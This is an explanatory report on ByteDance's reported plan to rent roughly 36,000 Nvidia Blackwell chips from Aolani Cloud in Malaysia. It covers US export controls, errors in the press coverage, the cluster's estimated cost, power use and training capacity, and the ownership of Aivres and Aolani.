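# ByteDance's access to Nvidia Blackwell chips through Aolani Cloud in Malaysia

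## What was reported in March 2026, and the background needed to follow it

On March 12, 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that ByteDance, the Chinese internet company behind the video app TikTok, was planning to use about 36,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips in Malaysia. ByteDance also develops artificial intelligence models and sells products that run on them. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the processors on which AI models run. The B200 belongs to its Blackwell generation, which US export rules keep out of China. Under the plan, Aolani Cloud, a company headquartered in Singapore, would own and operate the chips, and ByteDance would rent their computing power over a network.

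Tanna and Christy of Reuters, summarizing the Journal's story the same day, reported that the plan involved about 500 Blackwell computing systems with roughly 36,000 chips, at a likely cost of more than $2.5 billion. Tom's Hardware, in *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator*, identified the systems as NVL72 racks, cabinets in which 72 Blackwell chips work as one large computer. This matches the reported total, since 500 racks of 72 chips make 36,000. Aolani buys its servers from Aivres, which assembles them around Nvidia chips, according to an early version of the Reuters story in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper.

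ByteDance would use this Malaysian cluster for AI research and development outside China and to meet growing demand from customers worldwide. Its existing business makes that plausible. About a quarter of its revenue already comes from outside China, it has sizable AI teams in Singapore, San Jose and Seattle, and it runs more than a dozen AI apps, according to The Decoder's *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia*.

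### Why AI companies need so many chips

A GPU (graphics processing unit) does thousands of simple calculations at once. Engineers first built GPUs to draw images on a screen, but the chips also suit AI models, which consist of billions of numerical settings and work almost entirely by multiplying and adding large tables of numbers. To train a model, a developer runs text or images through it, measures the error in its output and adjusts the settings slightly, then repeats the process many times.

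A large model does not fit on one chip. A trillion parameters at two bytes each need two terabytes, roughly ten times the memory of a single B200, and training needs several times more for intermediate results. Developers therefore spread the model over many GPUs connected by fast links. Using more chips also shortens training. A job that would take one chip 800 years would take 10,000 chips about a month if the work divided perfectly. In practice it takes longer, because the work never divides perfectly.

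Models also need computation after training, to produce each answer. Fortune (2024), citing the technology publication The Information, reported that in June 2024 Alibaba, Baidu and ByteDance were telling corporate customers with heavy usage to wait in line. A ByteDance spokesperson declined to comment on "market rumors."

### Renting and buying

A company short of GPUs can buy servers or rent time on another company's. Large cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft rent out GPUs among many other services, while neoclouds such as Aolani do little else. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) defines neoclouds as cloud firms that buy Nvidia GPUs and rent out the computing.

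A buyer holds legal title to the chips, decides where they are kept and chooses what runs on them. A rental divides those powers between two companies. In the Malaysian plan, Aolani would keep the title; it said that its customers do not own the chips or have claims over them, according to The Decoder. As operator, it would also have physical control, so Aolani, but not ByteDance, could switch a server off or move it to another building. ByteDance would run the workload through what is usually called remote access. Its engineers could send programs and data to Malaysia, start a training run from another country and copy the finished model back.

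Data can also be moved physically instead of over a network. Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports that the country is being used* (2025) recounts an earlier Wall Street Journal story about Chinese engineers who flew to Malaysia in March 2025 carrying hard drives full of data for building AI.

A long lease on a whole cluster can give the customer nearly everything a buyer would get, for as long as the contract runs. It is hard to judge how close ByteDance would come to this, because neither Tanna and Christy nor Tom's Hardware gives a rental price or contract length, and Aolani told Reuters only that it aims to serve multiple companies across Asia and globally.

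### Export licenses, and why Washington restricts the chips

An export license is a government's permission to send a controlled item to a particular recipient, often with conditions. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, decides on license applications for goods with both civilian and military uses. It also writes the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) and investigates violations. Its authority continues after a chip leaves the country, so a company may also need a license to resell a controlled American chip from one foreign country to another.

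Talks in early 2026 over the H200, an older and weaker Nvidia chip, illustrate such conditions. The US government was willing to let ByteDance buy H200s on terms that Nvidia had not accepted, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Chip Sale to ByteDance Subject to US Govt Conditions* (2026), which cited a Reuters report. One term was a know-your-customer requirement, a duty to check who the users are, meant to keep the chips away from China's military. Washington made no comparable offer for Blackwell chips. In November 2025 it had blocked even the B30A, a slower Blackwell variant that Nvidia hoped to sell in China, according to The Decoder.

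The main reason for the controls is national security. US officials believe that China would use advanced chips to develop more sophisticated weapons systems, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). The hardware offers no way to separate civilian from military uses, because a GPU that trains a chatbot can equally well train software for picking out targets. Many supporters of the controls also want to preserve the American lead in AI. The restrictions do seem to hurt, since Chinese executives say they are stifling the country's AI development, according to Semafor's *ByteDance sidesteps US restrictions to buy Nvidia chips* (2026). Nvidia objects that the controls have handed the world's second-largest commercial market to foreign competitors.

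Remote access differs from diversion, in which someone moves controlled chips to a forbidden place or user after a lawful export. Singapore charged three men with fraud in March 2025 in a case of suspected diversion. According to Fortune (2025), its government said that servers that may have contained Nvidia's AI chips had gone from the United States to Singapore and then to Malaysia, and that it did not know their final destination. Later that year, The Information reported that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek was training models on thousands of smuggled Blackwell chips. *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026), a Bloomberg story published by Free Malaysia Today in November 2026, reported that two Chinese firms had installed Blackwell technology in a Shanghai data center.

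In those last two cases the chips were in China. In ByteDance's plan they would stay in Malaysia, and only data and results would cross the border. TechRepublic's *ByteDance's $2.5B AI Chip Deal Tests US Export Controls* (2026) explained that US rules restricted where advanced chips could go but not necessarily which customers could use them through a foreign cloud. The chips' location matters rather little if the concern is what Chinese organizations can compute. Eight months later, BIS moved against such rentals with a rule described in Haslam's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms' remote access* (2026).

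### Whose word each claim rests on

The Journal's story drew on unnamed people familiar with the matter, company registry documents, and spokespeople for Aolani and Nvidia. The reported size of the deal comes only from the unnamed people.

| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| About 500 Blackwell systems with roughly 36,000 B200 chips in Malaysia | Unnamed people familiar with the matter |
| Aivres supplies the servers | Unnamed sources |
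| The hardware would cost more than $2.5 billion | Unnamed sources, on condition that the plan goes through |
| Aolani would own and operate the cluster | Unnamed sources; Aolani says in general terms that its customers do not own the chips |
| ByteDance would use the cluster for research outside China and for global customers | The Journal's report, with no ByteDance statement behind it |
| Aolani has leased servers with Nvidia's older H100 chips to ByteDance since February 2025 | The Journal's report; The Decoder and Tom's Hardware repeat it without giving a basis |
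| Somebody has already made initial payments | Tom's Hardware, which writes "reportedly" and names no payer |
| Aolani dates from late 2023 and has a holding company in the Cayman Islands | Company registry documents |
| Aolani currently operates about $100 million of hardware | Aolani spokesperson |
| Aolani complies with all export control regulations that apply to it | Aolani spokesperson |
| Nvidia reviews every cloud partner before supplying it | Nvidia spokesperson |

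ByteDance did not immediately respond to Reuters, and the coverage contains no statement from the company on the deal. The first versions of the Reuters story, including one by Tanna and Christy that already had Aolani's reply, said Reuters "could not immediately verify" the Journal's report. A later version, which added Nvidia's reply, omits that sentence, but the omission does not confirm the report. Nvidia's spokesperson said the export rules deliberately allow cloud companies to build and run data centers outside the restricted countries. That is a defense of the rules, and it would be true whether or not the Malaysian cluster existed. In the remarks Reuters quoted or paraphrased, neither Nvidia nor Aolani mentioned ByteDance or gave a number of chips for the project.

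In September 2026, Aolani announced a collaboration with Nvidia and published a chip count. It expects to deploy 22,000 GPUs in Malaysia and the Philippines in early 2027, for a total of more than 48,000. The press release, *Aolani Collaborates With NVIDIA to Expand AI Factory Infrastructure* (LiveNews.co.nz, 2026), names no customer. Without the new chips, Aolani's total is a little over 26,000, about 10,000 fewer than the Journal's figure of 36,000 for the Malaysian cluster alone. The plan may have shrunk by then, or the 22,000 may include some of the 36,000, although the new chips are the later Blackwell Ultra type and the Journal reported B200s. The sources' number may also have been too high from the start. Aolani's figures therefore make a deployment in the tens of thousands credible, but they do not confirm 36,000 chips for ByteDance.

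### Errors in later coverage

Several outlets made errors when they repeated the story. W.Media's *ByteDance deploys 36,000 Nvidea B200 chips worth US$ 2.5 billion in Malaysia* (2026) refers to "some 500 Nvidea Blackwell GPUs" and, a sentence later, to 36,000 chips. The 500 are systems, each containing dozens of GPUs. The headline also describes the deployment as already happening, and Semafor wrote that the company "has gained access" to the chips. In March this was still a plan, and the Reuters text in The Standard gave the cost of the hardware "if the plan goes through."

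The most common mistake in the coverage was to describe ByteDance as the buyer of the chips. Semafor's headline did this, as did Engadget's *ByteDance will reportedly buy NVIDIA's latest AI chips* and Il Sole 24 Ore's *ByteDance acquires 36,000 Nvidia chips to boost AI outside China*. Semafor's text correctly describes ByteDance as renting computing power, and Engadget's says Aolani is buying the components. The mistake matters because a buyer with a Chinese parent company would have needed a US license even for delivery in Malaysia. Engadget also wrote that ByteDance was planning to "inject" $2.5 billion. That sum is the estimated cost of the hardware, and Tom's Hardware noted that it was not completely clear who was funding it.

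Engadget also attributed the description of the cluster's intended uses to ByteDance, writing that the company "says" it, though the description came from the Journal. Law (2026), in *ByteDance Gains Access To NVIDIA Blackwell-Powered AI Chips*, did the same. Engadget also wrote that an Aolani representative told Reuters ByteDance would be just one of many customers. In the Reuters report, Aolani referred to "multiple companies" without naming any.

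The cluster's planned site is in Malaysia, but Aolani gives Singapore as its headquarters, and its holding company is in the Cayman Islands. Reports differ on the company's nationality. TechRepublic called it a "Malaysian cloud operator," and Zuhair, in *NVIDIA's Blackwell B200 Chips Are Reportedly Accessible to China's ByteDance*, called it a "Malaysian cloud firm." Xinhua's *Singapore firm plans for up to 500MW AI data center capacity* (2026) calls it "Singapore-founded," and the consultancy Trivium China, in *ByteDance taps cloud loophole to access Nvidia chips* (2026), described it as Singaporean from the first week of coverage.

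Tom's Hardware ran its story under the line that the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) "is also on board," but that claim deserves caution. The article quotes nobody from BIS and mentions no license or ruling for this project. It gives only its own reading of the rules, under which exports of such chips to Malaysia typically needed no license. That reading may well be right, but a transaction that needs no license can go ahead without BIS expressing a view on it.

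## The hardware: what 36,000 Blackwell chips cost, consume and can train

Nobody involved has published specifications for the Malaysian cluster. Estimates of its cost, power use and training capacity therefore rely on two reported numbers, about 500 systems and roughly 36,000 chips, and on published hardware figures. These estimates describe the plan as the Journal reported it, and a smaller deployment would lower them roughly in proportion.

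### Inside an NVL72 rack

The chip count suggests that the systems are NVL72 racks. Reuters wrote only of Blackwell computing systems, and manufacturers also sell Blackwell chips in servers of eight. Five hundred of those servers would hold only 4,000 chips, while 500 racks of 72 would hold the reported 36,000. Tom's Hardware names the GB200 NVL72 but gives no source, so its writer may have made the same inference. The newer GB300 rack also holds 72 chips, but those are B300s, and the Journal reported B200s.

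Nvidia's product page describes the GB200 NVL72 as a liquid-cooled rack with 72 Blackwell GPUs and 36 Grace CPUs, the general-purpose processors that manage the work and feed data to the GPUs. NVLink, Nvidia's own connection between chips, lets every GPU exchange data with the other 71 at 1.8 terabytes per second, for a total of 130 terabytes per second across the rack. The GPUs together have 13.4 terabytes of fast memory.

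A large model works in layers, and the close links between chips matter because the multiplications in one layer can be too large for a single chip. Several chips each compute a slice of the layer, then combine their partial results before the next layer can begin. They do this twice for every layer, once while the model makes its prediction and again while the software works out how to correct it. Chips are idle while they wait for data.

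Connections between racks are much slower than those within a rack. Each GPU's network card runs at 400 gigabits (50 gigabytes) per second, according to the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. NVLink carries 900 gigabytes per second in each direction, 18 times as much. Developers therefore try to keep the slices of a layer within one rack and give different racks different batches of text. The racks then have to share their corrections only once per training step, and can do much of that while still calculating.

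The fast links in an eight-chip server connect only those eight chips. A trillion-parameter model takes up two terabytes, more than one such server can hold, so it would also have to use the slower network between servers. One rack has several times the memory the model needs.

Nvidia projects that its Blackwell racks would train a model with 1.8 trillion parameters four times as fast as the H100, its previous generation of chip. The projection compares 456 racks with 4,096 eight-chip H100 servers, or about 32,800 chips on each side, which is nearly the size of the Malaysian cluster. The chips alone would not explain the whole gain. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that a B200 performs about 2.5 times as well as an H100, so the rest would have to come from the links, the memory and the software.

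### Cost

At $2.5 billion, the hardware costs about $5 million for each of the 500 racks, or about $69,000 for each of the 36,000 chips. Both figures are minimums, because the Journal's sources said "more than" $2.5 billion. The per-chip figure is higher than the price of a bare chip because it includes a share of the rack's other parts. Besides the processors, a datasheet from the server maker Supermicro (2025) for its version of the rack lists network cards, storage drives, power shelves and a cooling unit with pumps.

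The estimate may leave out substantial costs. In The Standard's *China's ByteDance gets access to top Nvidia AI chips, WSJ reports*, it covers "the hardware involved", which need not include the building, the grid connection, backup generators or the cooling plant outside the hall. It may or may not include the switches and cables that join the racks into one cluster, or the storage servers for training data. Electricity, staff and repairs are additional annual costs.

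The costs of complete data centers give a rough check on the reported $2.5 billion. The research group Epoch AI estimates the size and cost of such sites from satellite images, permits and company disclosures. Its *AI data centers updates* (2026) puts Meta's site in Aiken at $4.9 billion for 58,300 B300 chips, or $84,000 per chip. The latest expansion of OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, added 100,800 B300s for $7.8 billion, or $77,000 each. At those rates, a site for 36,000 chips would cost $2.8 billion to $3.0 billion. The B300 is a newer and probably more expensive chip, so the comparison is loose, but it makes the reported figure believable. Aolani has about $100 million of hardware in operation, so who would pay the $2.5 billion is a significant question.

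### Power

A GB200 module combines two Blackwell chips with one Grace CPU and draws up to 2,700 watts, according to *NVIDIA Blackwell Deployments*, a guide from Exxact, which sells such systems. A rack has 36 modules, so the modules alone need about 97 kilowatts. Switches, network cards, drives and power-supply losses bring a full rack to about 120 to 130 kilowatts, the usual planning figure. Five hundred racks would then need 60 to 65 megawatts before cooling.

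That may be slightly low. Epoch AI's estimates for Aiken and the Abilene expansion imply that computing equipment uses 2.0 to 2.2 kilowatts per chip. At that rate, 36,000 chips would need 74 to 80 megawatts. The difference is partly because the B300 uses more power than the B200.

Cooling and other building systems add to this. To estimate a whole facility's peak power, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) multiplies the computing equipment's power by about 1.2 for giants such as Google and Amazon and by 1.4 for most other operators. The higher factor raises 60 to 65 megawatts to 84 to 91. Average draw would be lower, since AI data centers typically use 60 to 80 percent of their capacity, according to Epoch AI's overview of large sites. That suggests 50 to 73 megawatts on average, at least as much as Epoch AI says would supply a city the size of Albany,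 New York.

### How long a large training run would take

Researchers measure the size of a training run by the number of arithmetic operations it takes, and the largest runs now exceed 10^26. The time the Malaysian cluster would need for 10^26 operations depends on the number of chips, the speed of each chip and the share of that speed that goes into useful work.

Published speeds for a Blackwell chip differ, mostly because they describe different versions. Exxact gives 2.2 × 10^15 operations per second for a stand-alone B200, using the 16-bit numbers common in training. It gives 5 × 10^15 for the two-chip GB200 module, or 2.5 × 10^15 per chip, and SemiAnalysis gives the same per-chip figure for the NVL72 rack. Nvidia lists 360 × 10^15 for the 72-chip rack, or 5 × 10^15 per chip. That is twice as high, apparently because it assumes sparsity, in which the chip skips zeros that fall in a fixed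 pattern. Ordinary training can seldom use sparsity, so the lower "dense" figure is the right one here.

The number of chips is the Journal's 36,000. For the share of useful work, 40 percent is a reasonable assumption for a well-run cluster, with the rest lost to waiting for data, communication between chips and breakdowns. It is the softest of the inputs, because actual utilization depends on the model and on the skill of the engineers. The calculation is then:

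- 36,000 × 2.5 × 10^15 = 9.0 × 10^19 operations per second at full speed
- 9.0 × 10^19 × 0.40 = 3.6 × 10^19 useful operations per second
- 10^26 ÷ (3.6 × 10^19) ≈ 2.8 million seconds, or about 32 days

The run would take just over five weeks at the stand-alone B200's speed. Utilization makes a larger difference, as the run would take 43 days at 30 percent utilization and 26 days at 50 percent. Developers can also train partly with 8-bit numbers, which the chip processes twice as fast, but they must take more care to keep the training stable.

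A run of this size is enough to train very capable models. Most Claude models that the American company Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, according to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on December 4 of that year by Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer. They include some that set new performance marks, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). The operation counts include the later stages of training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post by backslashN on the forum LessWrong that cites a clarification on Twitter.

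Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, thought the larger Claude models, such as Fable, were probably exceptions that had used more, and reasoned from a possible 3 × 10^26 for Fable 5.0. If this outsider's guess is right, the Malaysian cluster would need a little over three months for such a run.

Estimates for some well-known 2025 models give similar results. The operation counts come from Epoch AI's data, as republished in *Power & grid demand*, and the training times are those counts divided by 3.6 × 10^19 useful operations per second.

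| Model | Developer | Estimated operations | Time on the whole cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 6 × 10^25 | 20 days |
| Grok 3 | xAI | 3 × 10^26 | 102 days |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | 4 × 10^26 | 128 days |
| Grok 4 | xAI | 5 × 10^26 | 161 days |

The cluster could handle a training run on the scale of most leading models if ByteDance had all of it to itself and the racks shared one fast network, but neither condition is certain. Tom's Hardware describes a single cluster but doesn't name a site. If Aolani spread the racks over buildings far apart, a single large run would be slower and harder to manage.

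Before the final training run, a developer also runs many smaller experiments to choose the data, design and settings, and some of them fail. The same number of operations can produce models of different quality. According to Radar Digital, Kaplan credits rapid progress in algorithms for Anthropic's low totals. ByteDance would get comparable models from 10^26 operations only if its methods were about as efficient as Anthropic's.

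### Compared with the largest data centers

Data centers use different chips, so Epoch AI converts their capacity into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would do the same amount of computing. At 2.5 H100-equivalents per B200, the Malaysian cluster's 36,000 chips come to about 90,000. The figures for existing sites are estimates from late 2026, and the power column excludes cooling.

| Site | Country | H100-equivalents | Power (megawatts) | Size relative to the Malaysian cluster |
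|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | United States | 1,112,000 | 946 | 12.4 times |
| OpenAI Stargate Abilene | United States | 1,019,000 | 824 | 11.3 times |
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | United States | 818,000 | 1,037 | 9.1 times |
| Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta | United States | 769,000 | 636 | 8.5 times |
| DayOne Nusajaya | Malaysia | 584,000 | 473 | 6.5 times |
| The Malaysian cluster, as reported | Malaysia | 90,000 | 60–65 | 1 |
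| Huawei Horinger | China | 81,000 | 170 | 0.9 times |

The cluster's 90,000 H100-equivalents would be about 8 percent of the capacity of SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, the largest site. In March 2026, when the Journal published its story, they would have been about 18 percent of the capacity of the largest site. The record has doubled every seven months since 2024, according to Epoch AI, so a cluster of fixed size quickly becomes small by comparison. In August 2024 the Malaysian cluster would have been the largest in the world, ahead of a site with 80,000 H100-equivalents.

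A data center's size overstates the computing power a single developer can use to train one model, because owners often divide large sites among several users and many jobs. A customer with sole use of 36,000 chips might have more computing power for a training run than a customer with a small part of Colossus 2.

The reported cluster would not be unusually large for Malaysia. Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* (2026) puts the capital cost of the Nusajaya site, in the state of Johor, at $17.9 billion and lists its chip owner as unknown.

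The cluster looks much bigger when compared with China's own data centers. Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is probably one of the largest in the country, and Cottier and Bye found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed it. Their 90 percent range for Horinger is 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, so its capacity could be well above or below that of 36,000 B200s.

### Compared with the H200 and Huawei's chips

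The H200, which Washington was prepared to let ByteDance buy on conditions, has the same computing speed as the H100 but more memory. A B200 is therefore about 2.5 times as fast as an H200, and 36,000 B200s match some 90,000 H200s in arithmetic. The difference in memory per chip is smaller, with 186 gigabytes for the B200 and 141 for the H200, but it grows when the chips are linked. H200s normally come eight to a server, with about 1.1 terabytes between them, according to an analysis on longform.social. An NVL72 rack pools twelve times as much.

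Huawei, China's leading developer of AI chips, has relied mainly on the Ascend 910C. Cottier and Bye rate it at 0.76 of an H100, so one B200 equals about 3.3 of them, and matching the Malaysian cluster would take roughly 118,000. Huawei compensates by linking more chips in each system. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* describes a system that joins 384 Ascend 910Cs and delivers 300 × 10^15 dense 16-bit operations per second, against 180 × 10^15 for an NVL72, which has less than a fifth as many chips.

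That approach uses more electricity for the same computing power. Horinger needs 170 megawatts for its 81,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), or about 2.1 kilowatts for each. The Malaysian cluster would need around 0.7 kilowatts for each. China has plenty of energy, so the extra consumption may be manageable there, but an operator with a fixed power connection would get about three times as much computing from Blackwell chips.

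The software for Chinese chips is also bug-prone, unstable and poorly documented, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. The paper predicts that Chinese developers will keep preferring Western chips for training for at least the next few years. Engineers who have to work around software faults get less performance from a chip than its specifications list, so 118,000 Ascends would probably train a model more slowly than 36,000 B200s. Huawei's next generation of chips has begun to arrive, with about 33,000 Ascend 950PRs at Huawei's data center in Wuhu, according to Epoch AI's November 2026 records.

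### If the cluster served users

ByteDance reportedly wants to use the chips to serve customers as well as for research. If half the cluster served customers and the other half were used for training, a training run of 10^26 operations would take 64 days instead of 32.

Serving also puts different demands on the hardware. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the chips have to read the model's parameters from memory again for each token. Reading often takes longer than the multiplication that follows. An NVL72 rack can read 576 terabytes per second, so it can go through a two-terabyte model at most 288 times a second. Operators handle many conversations together because one pass through the model can add a token to each of them.

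For this reason, H100-equivalents are a poor guide to serving performance. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives the example of the H20, which Nvidia sold in China until April 2025. The H20 counts as only about 0.15 of an H100, yet it is arguably better at serving users. Similarly, the B200's serving advantage over the H200 could be larger or smaller than 2.5 times, depending on the model and the number of users.

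An NVL72 rack helps most with mixture-of-experts models, which contain many specialized parts, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them. All the experts must be in memory because the next token may need different ones. SemiAnalysis explains that a rack can spread the experts over dozens of chips without using the slower outside network. Nvidia advertises serving 30 times as fast as with H100s, but that is a projection for very large models with long inputs and strict limits on delay, and smaller models would gain less.

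A serving cluster is easier to divide than a training cluster. Each rack can run its own copy of a model, so 500 racks could be spread across several buildings or countries with little loss. Breakdowns matter less because a failed rack interrupts only the conversations on it, whereas in training it can stop the whole run. But demand varies with the time of day, so an operator that buys enough chips for the busiest hour has idle ones at night, which it can use for experiments.

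Reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, overlaps with serving. The model produces many attempts at a problem, software scores them, and training then strengthens whatever led to the better ones. Much of the computing goes into producing the attempts, which is the same work as serving users. This stage can make a model much more capable. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were nearly equal at predicting text after their initial training, yet they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities, as Radar Digital reported. Racks that suit serving would therefore also help ByteDance improve a model it had already trained elsewhere.

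## The companies that own, supply and finance the cluster

Under the reported plan, Nvidia would sell the chips to Aivres, a server maker in California. Aivres would build the servers and deliver them to Aolani, which would run them in Malaysia and rent their computing power to ByteDance. None of the contracts is public, so the entries below on ownership and payment are based on the Journal's account and on how such sales normally work.

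| Step | Who then holds title | Who pays | Who checks the next party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia sells chips to Aivres in the United States | Aivres | Aivres pays Nvidia | Nvidia |
| Aivres builds servers and ships them to Aolani | Aolani | Aolani pays Aivres, from an unknown source of money | Aivres as the seller, and Nvidia, which also reviews cloud companies that buy through server makers |
| Aolani rents computing power to ByteDance | Still Aolani | ByteDance pays Aolani a rent that neither has published | Aolani |

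### Aivres and its exports

Aivres builds Nvidia's chips into servers and racks, and Nvidia lists it as an "elite" partner, the highest tier of its partner program, according to Faisal's *CBS Investigation* (2026), a summary of CBS News reporting.

The New York Times reviewed thousands of shipping records, corporate documents and supply contracts and found that Aivres shipped at least $5.6 billion of technology to Southeast Asia from April 2024 to February 2026, according to a September 2026 summary in Asia Times. Computers with Blackwell chips made up more than $3 billion of that. Those servers ultimately served Chinese customers including ByteDance and Alibaba. The Malaysian cluster would cost more than $2.5 billion, close to the value of all the Blackwell computers that Aivres sent to the region in those 23 months.

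An earlier, smaller deal in Indonesia followed the same route. INF Tech, a Shanghai startup that develops AI for finance and health, rented 2,300 Blackwell chips from a company in Jakarta, according to the Tom's Hardware article *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs*, which drew on a November 2025 Journal investigation. Nvidia had sold the chips to Aivres in California. They filled 32 racks, about a sixteenth of the number in the Malaysian plan. Lawyers considered the arrangement legal.

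Some summaries of these investigations confuse rental with smuggling. Prokerala's *How blacklisted Chinese firm gained access to America's latest AI chip tech* (2026) says Aivres's exports went to Southeast Asia and were then "diverted to China." Asia Times' fuller account of the same New York Times investigation says the servers served Chinese customers, which they could do without leaving Southeast Asia. Asia Times also wrote that the Journal had found Aivres servers diverted into China in November 2025. If this refers to the INF Tech story, it is also wrong, because a company in Jakarta was operating those chips.

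### Who owns Aivres

Aivres was originally the American arm of Inspur, one of China's largest server makers. In March 2023 BIS added Inspur Group to the Entity List, which names foreign organizations that need a license to receive American goods. These licenses are often refused. The US government was concerned that Inspur was acquiring American technology to support China's military modernization, according to *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026), a Reuters story published by AsiaOne.

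The American business changed its name within months. Inspur Electronic Information Industry, the group's Shenzhen-listed company, called its wholly owned US unit Aivres Systems in its August 2023 half-year report, after calling it Inspur Systems in an earlier filing. Asia Times noted that the company's 2023 annual report, published in April 2024, did not mention Aivres or any US operations. The US unit kept the same offices and workforce, according to Prokerala's summary of the New York Times investigation.

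Reports conflict on who currently owns Aivres. Asia Times, citing the Wall Street Journal, says Inspur owns 33 percent of Aivres, but it also calls Aivres a subsidiary of Inspur, which normally implies control. PC Gamer (*A Wall Street Journal investigation claims to have tracked how 2,300 Nvidia*) says the one-third stake is in Aivres's parent company, which is consistent with the 33 percent figure if the parent owns all of Aivres. A columnist on the Chinese financial site Eastmoney wrote that Aivres had become a sister company of the Shenzhen-listed business. Some Chinese commentators believe that China Greatwall Technology Group, a state-owned company that is not on the Entity List, now fully controls Aivres, but they cite no official announcement.

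CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* calls the companies it investigated Chinese-owned. That could be true even if Inspur holds only a third, because other Chinese investors may hold the rest. Reuters wrote more cautiously of "ownership ties to Inspur," and neither company answered its questions. Inspur's past full ownership is therefore well documented, but the evidence for the size of its current stake comes mainly from the Journal's reporting.

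### Whether US rules on affiliates reached Aivres

The size of the stake matters because BIS has changed how it treats the affiliates of listed companies. Before September 2025, a license requirement for a company on the Entity List did not automatically extend to the separate companies it owned, so BIS had to list them by name. In March 2025 it added six Inspur subsidiaries, which the Commerce Department said had contributed to supercomputers for the Chinese military, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US adds Chinese entities to export restrictions list, including Inspur units* (2025). Aivres was not among the six, although the House Committee on Foreign Affairs had urged BIS in December 2023 to trace the ownership of sanctioned companies.

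On September 29, 2025, BIS issued the Affiliates Rule, which extended the restrictions to foreign entities at least 50 percent owned by listed companies, according to the law firm Cleary Gottlieb's memo *US significantly expands export control restricted party lists to reach affiliates*. The 33 percent stake in Aivres is below that threshold. Even a larger stake might not have brought Aivres under the rule, because the rule applies to foreign entities and Aivres is an American company.

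The rule was also in force for only six weeks. BIS suspended it for a year from November 10, 2025, as part of a trade truce with China, so it did not apply when the Journal reported the Malaysian plan in March 2026. While in force, it gave companies an "affirmative responsibility" to find out who owned the foreign entities they dealt with. Aivres would have had that duty in a sale to Aolani.

In May 2026 BIS issued guidance that chipmakers need a license to sell advanced computing products to any company whose ultimate parent, the company at the top of its ownership chain, is based in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The guidance applies even if the customer itself is based elsewhere, according to Asia Times. It might not cover Aivres even if the claim about China Greatwall is true, because a one-third shareholder is not normally an ultimate parent. Export licenses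 also cover goods that leave the country, but a sale from Nvidia to Aivres takes place inside the United States. The guidance is easier to apply when Aivres then ships a server to a foreign customer.

None of these measures clearly applied to Aivres, and the US government had not accused it of wrongdoing by late November 2026, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *CBS News finds Nvidia sells top AI chips* (2026). Nvidia acted first. Reuters reported on December 1, 2026, that a spokesperson said Nvidia had no plans to sell to Aivres and was finishing a review of the company. The report came more than three years after Aivres dropped the Inspur name and less than a week after CBS News reported that Nvidia still listed Aivres as an elite partner.

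### Who owns Aolani

A group of investors set up Aolani in late 2023. The Decoder names one of them, the Singapore venture capital firm K3 Ventures, but does not identify the others or give the size of K3's stake. Aolani's ownership is hard to check because its holding company is in the Cayman Islands, where shareholder registers are not public. Aolani's chief executive is Nicholas Chia.

Aolani's owners matter for the same reason as those of Aivres. If a Chinese company controlled the Cayman holding company, Aolani's ultimate parent would be Chinese, and selling Blackwell chips to it would require a US license. No report suggests that a Chinese company has such control. K3 is based in Singapore, and Aolani says it complies with all applicable export controls. But the public evidence does not rule out a large Chinese shareholder.

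Aolani has been an Nvidia Cloud Partner since 2023, according to its September 2026 announcement on LiveNews.co.nz, so it must have gained that status within months of its founding. RiCloud AI, a California company with a parent in Shenzhen, also became a partner quickly, only about ten weeks after its incorporation, Faisal reported. Partner status is therefore weak evidence that a company has a long record or that Nvidia investigated it deeply.

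The Journal described Aolani as a first-tier Nvidia cloud partner. Tom's Hardware explains that this status brings certification and priority access to Nvidia's newest chips, which is valuable when demand exceeds supply. The status neither includes nor replaces an export license, and Nvidia still has to make sure each shipment complies with BIS rules.

ByteDance was already a customer by then. Aolani has reportedly leased it servers with H100 chips in Malaysia since February 2025, a little over a year after Aolani was founded. Tom's Hardware speculated that leasing hardware to ByteDance was probably Aolani's main business and that the H100 servers were a trial for something bigger. This is consistent with Aolani being a young company with $100 million of hardware and one publicly known large customer, but Aolani has said it intends to serve multiple companies.

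### How Nvidia checks cloud companies

Nvidia says its field operations, finance and compliance teams must clear every cloud partner before that partner can receive Nvidia products, even through another manufacturer. By that account, Nvidia would have had to approve Aolani even though Aolani was buying from Aivres. Responding to the New York Times investigation, Nvidia spokesman John Rizzo said of the server makers that Nvidia sells only to well-known partners, which work with it to keep sales within the export rules.

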